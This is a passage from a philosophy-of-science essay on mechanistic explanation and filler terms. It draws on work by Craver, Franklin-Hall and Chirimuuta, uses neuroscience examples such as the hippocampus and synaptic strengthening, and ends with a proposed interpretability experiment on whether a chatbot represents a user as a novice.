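Chirimuuta's main case is normalization, in which a circuit divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons. Neuroscientists have found this calculation in both the fruit fly's sense of smell and the visual cortex of mammals, and different mechanisms seem to carry it out. Chirimuuta thinks the calculation is so widespread because it is efficient. A description of one of the mechanisms would not explain why it is so widespread. Marr had already allowed for explanations like Chirimuuta's at his computational level. Rumana notes in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* that Marr expected this level to explain "what the device does and why".

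Mechanists can accept more of this than Chirimuuta suggests. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish explaining how something came about from explaining how its parts produce it. They consider it legitimate to explain the kidney's control of salt in the blood either by its evolution or by the activities of the kidney's parts. If natural selection or learning made the forest animal's neuron efficient, its efficiency helps explain how the neuron came to be as it is. The claim that selection or learning did this needs evidence, because a neuron could match the light around it for some other reason. Researchers could test it by raising some of the animals in brighter light or comparing them with relatives that live in the open.

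### Which details count

Some critics think mechanists must prefer the explanation with the most detail. Craver denies this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, and he and David Kaplan answered them at length in 2020. As Siegel and Craver summarize this position, an explanation of how parts produce a behaviour must reveal something about the mechanism, but it need not describe all of it, and more detail does not by itself make it better.

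Only relevant details count. Craver and Kaplan take their standard of relevance from Woodward, so a detail is relevant if changing it would make a difference to what someone is trying to explain. If a homeowner asks why the furnace comes on at 18 degrees instead of 20, the position of the thermostat's contact is relevant, but the colour of its case is not. Nor is the melting point of brass, even though one of the mechanism's parts is made of it.

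Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have still not said which details an explanation should include. A neuron releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other, and textbooks explain this with channels, ions and changes in voltage. She describes three worse explanations that also mention organized parts and make no false statements about the cell:

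- **A side effect:** The membrane trembles slightly whenever neurotransmitter binds to it, and calcium later enters the far end of the cell. The explanation goes from binding to trembling to calcium, although the trembling does nothing.
- **Odd parts:** The explanation divides the neuron into four chunks of equal length. The first changes the state of the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter.
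- **Too much detail:** The explanation follows every atom.

Woodward's standard excludes the trembling, because the neuron would still release neurotransmitter if someone stopped it from trembling. The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Craver has proposed that a part is a genuine component if changing it can change what the whole does, and if setting off the behaviour of the whole changes the part. The quarters meet both conditions, because damaging one can stop the release, and setting off the release changes all of them. Requiring that scientists can detect the parts with several instruments would not help either, because an electron microscope shows how dense the material is in each place, and the scientist divides the picture into parts.

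If taking a neuron apart into channels improves an explanation, it seems that taking the channels apart into atoms should improve it further. Franklin-Hall calls this the "stop problem". She concludes that the mechanists' standards "remain promissory notes". If she is right, "component" and "level" are filler terms in the theory of explanation.

Her criticism of the proposed tests is convincing, but there is a reason to prefer channels to quarter-neurons. Someone who knows about the channels can predict that tetrodotoxin, which blocks the sodium current, will stop the signal before it reaches the far end. The explanation with four chunks doesn't support this prediction because it mentions nothing that the toxin acts on. But the same reasoning favours atoms over channels, since a complete description of the atoms would in principle let someone answer even more questions. Woodward has argued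 that claims about larger things can sometimes explain better than claims about their parts, a position that Franklin-Hall criticizes in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*. People can identify filler terms without settling that dispute, because they only need to know whether an explanation has any content, and it can have some without being at the best level.

### A test for abstractions

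We may be able to tell a justified abstraction from a filler term just by asking what would happen if things were different. A justified abstraction leaves out detail but still lets people answer such questions correctly, while a bare filler term supports no answers beyond the data they already have. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, reports that mechanists and their critics, including Chirimuuta and Weiskopf, agree that explanations should answer questions of this kind. The questions can be about changes that nobody is able to make. Weiskopf points out that astronomers can explain how a disc of gas around a black hole behaves, though they cannot do anything to it.

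The same statement can pass the test for one question and fail it for another. In an example from Siegel and Craver, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure p, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, where R is a constant. Suppose the balloon holds 2 litres at 20 degrees Celsius (293 kelvin) and bursts at 2.1 litres. If Anna heats it to 50 degrees (323 kelvin) and the pressure hardly changes, the gas would expand to 2 × 323 ÷ 293, or about 2.2 litres, so the balloon pops. At 30 degrees the gas would have reached only 2.07 litres, and the balloon would not have popped. The law therefore helps explain why the balloon popped, even though it leaves out the gas molecules.

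But if Anna asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates more precisely what she wants explained. She can still use it to answer many questions about what would happen at other temperatures, so if we judged explanations only by the number of such answers, we would wrongly count the law as one. To explain the expansion, the answers have to go beyond what her question already takes for granted.

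Patients who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can hardly form new memories of events. If someone asks how the hippocampus makes such memories possible, the answer "the hippocampus encodes memories" adds nothing to that finding. It does not help predict what would happen if a drug blocked one type of receptor, or explain why people remember some events and not others. Siegel and Craver call a similar answer "hollow".

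A neuroscientist could do better by describing how connections between neurons become stronger, which Povich gives as a favourite example among mechanists. At certain receptors, a magnesium ion blocks a channel in the receiving neuron. If that neuron is active enough, the ion leaves and calcium enters, starting reactions that add receptors of another type and strengthen the connection. So a signal that arrives while the receiving neuron is inactive should not strengthen the connection in this way, a prediction that does not come from the patients' symptoms. This account is still far from explaining how a person remembers an event such as a wedding.

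True answers about interventions can also mislead. Siegel and Craver imagine that removing a brain region stops people from recalling things, but only because the surgery makes a neighbouring region swell. It would be true that recall would fail if surgeons removed the first region, yet that region might have no part in recall. Stimulating it could likewise produce memories only because the activity spread to the neighbouring region. An experimenter would have to prevent the swelling or the spread and see whether the effect remained.

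The sentence "This gene codes for insulin" leaves out the ribosome and everything else that builds the protein, but biologists can still use it to predict how a change to one codon would alter the protein. They can also predict that bacteria will make insulin's chain of amino acids if given a suitable copy of the coding sequence, and drug companies have used microbes to make human insulin since the 1980s. But biologists can't use the sentence to explain, for example, when the pancreas releases insulin or why a particular patient has too little.

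A biologist gets these answers from knowing the genetic code, and someone who has never heard of codons could not get them from the sentence alone. The test therefore has to cover what people can do with a sentence as well as its wording. This fits Craver's view that whether a term is filler depends on its users, but it makes the verdicts less clear-cut. "The hippocampus encodes memories" could pass if the speaker were using it as shorthand for a detailed account that let them answer new questions correctly.

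Suppose a chatbot gives simpler explanations to people who ask simple questions, and a researcher explains this by saying that the model represents the user as a novice. If the simple explanations are her only evidence, she has just redescribed them. But she may also have found a direction in the model's activations that separates conversations with novices from conversations with experts. She could then predict that shifting the activations toward "expert" will make the chatbot stop defining basic terms, while it still answers the same question in the same language.

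The direction might instead track plain wording, and shifting it could change the answers in much the same way. The researcher could test this by having a chemist write in short, plain sentences and mention that she teaches chemistry at a university. If the model represents how much the user knows, the measurement along the direction should move toward "expert" and the answers should become more technical, but neither should change much if it represents only the style of the messages. Egan might call "novice" a gloss on the model's calculations, but we would still predict a different result under that label than under "plain wording".

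If the prediction failed, the researcher's sentence would be false, but not empty. Until someone does the experiment, she can say what her claim predicts but not whether it passes the test, which requires correct answers. If shifting the direction changed the chatbot's answers about chemistry but not about tax law, she could keep the verb and claim only that the model represents the user as new to chemistry.
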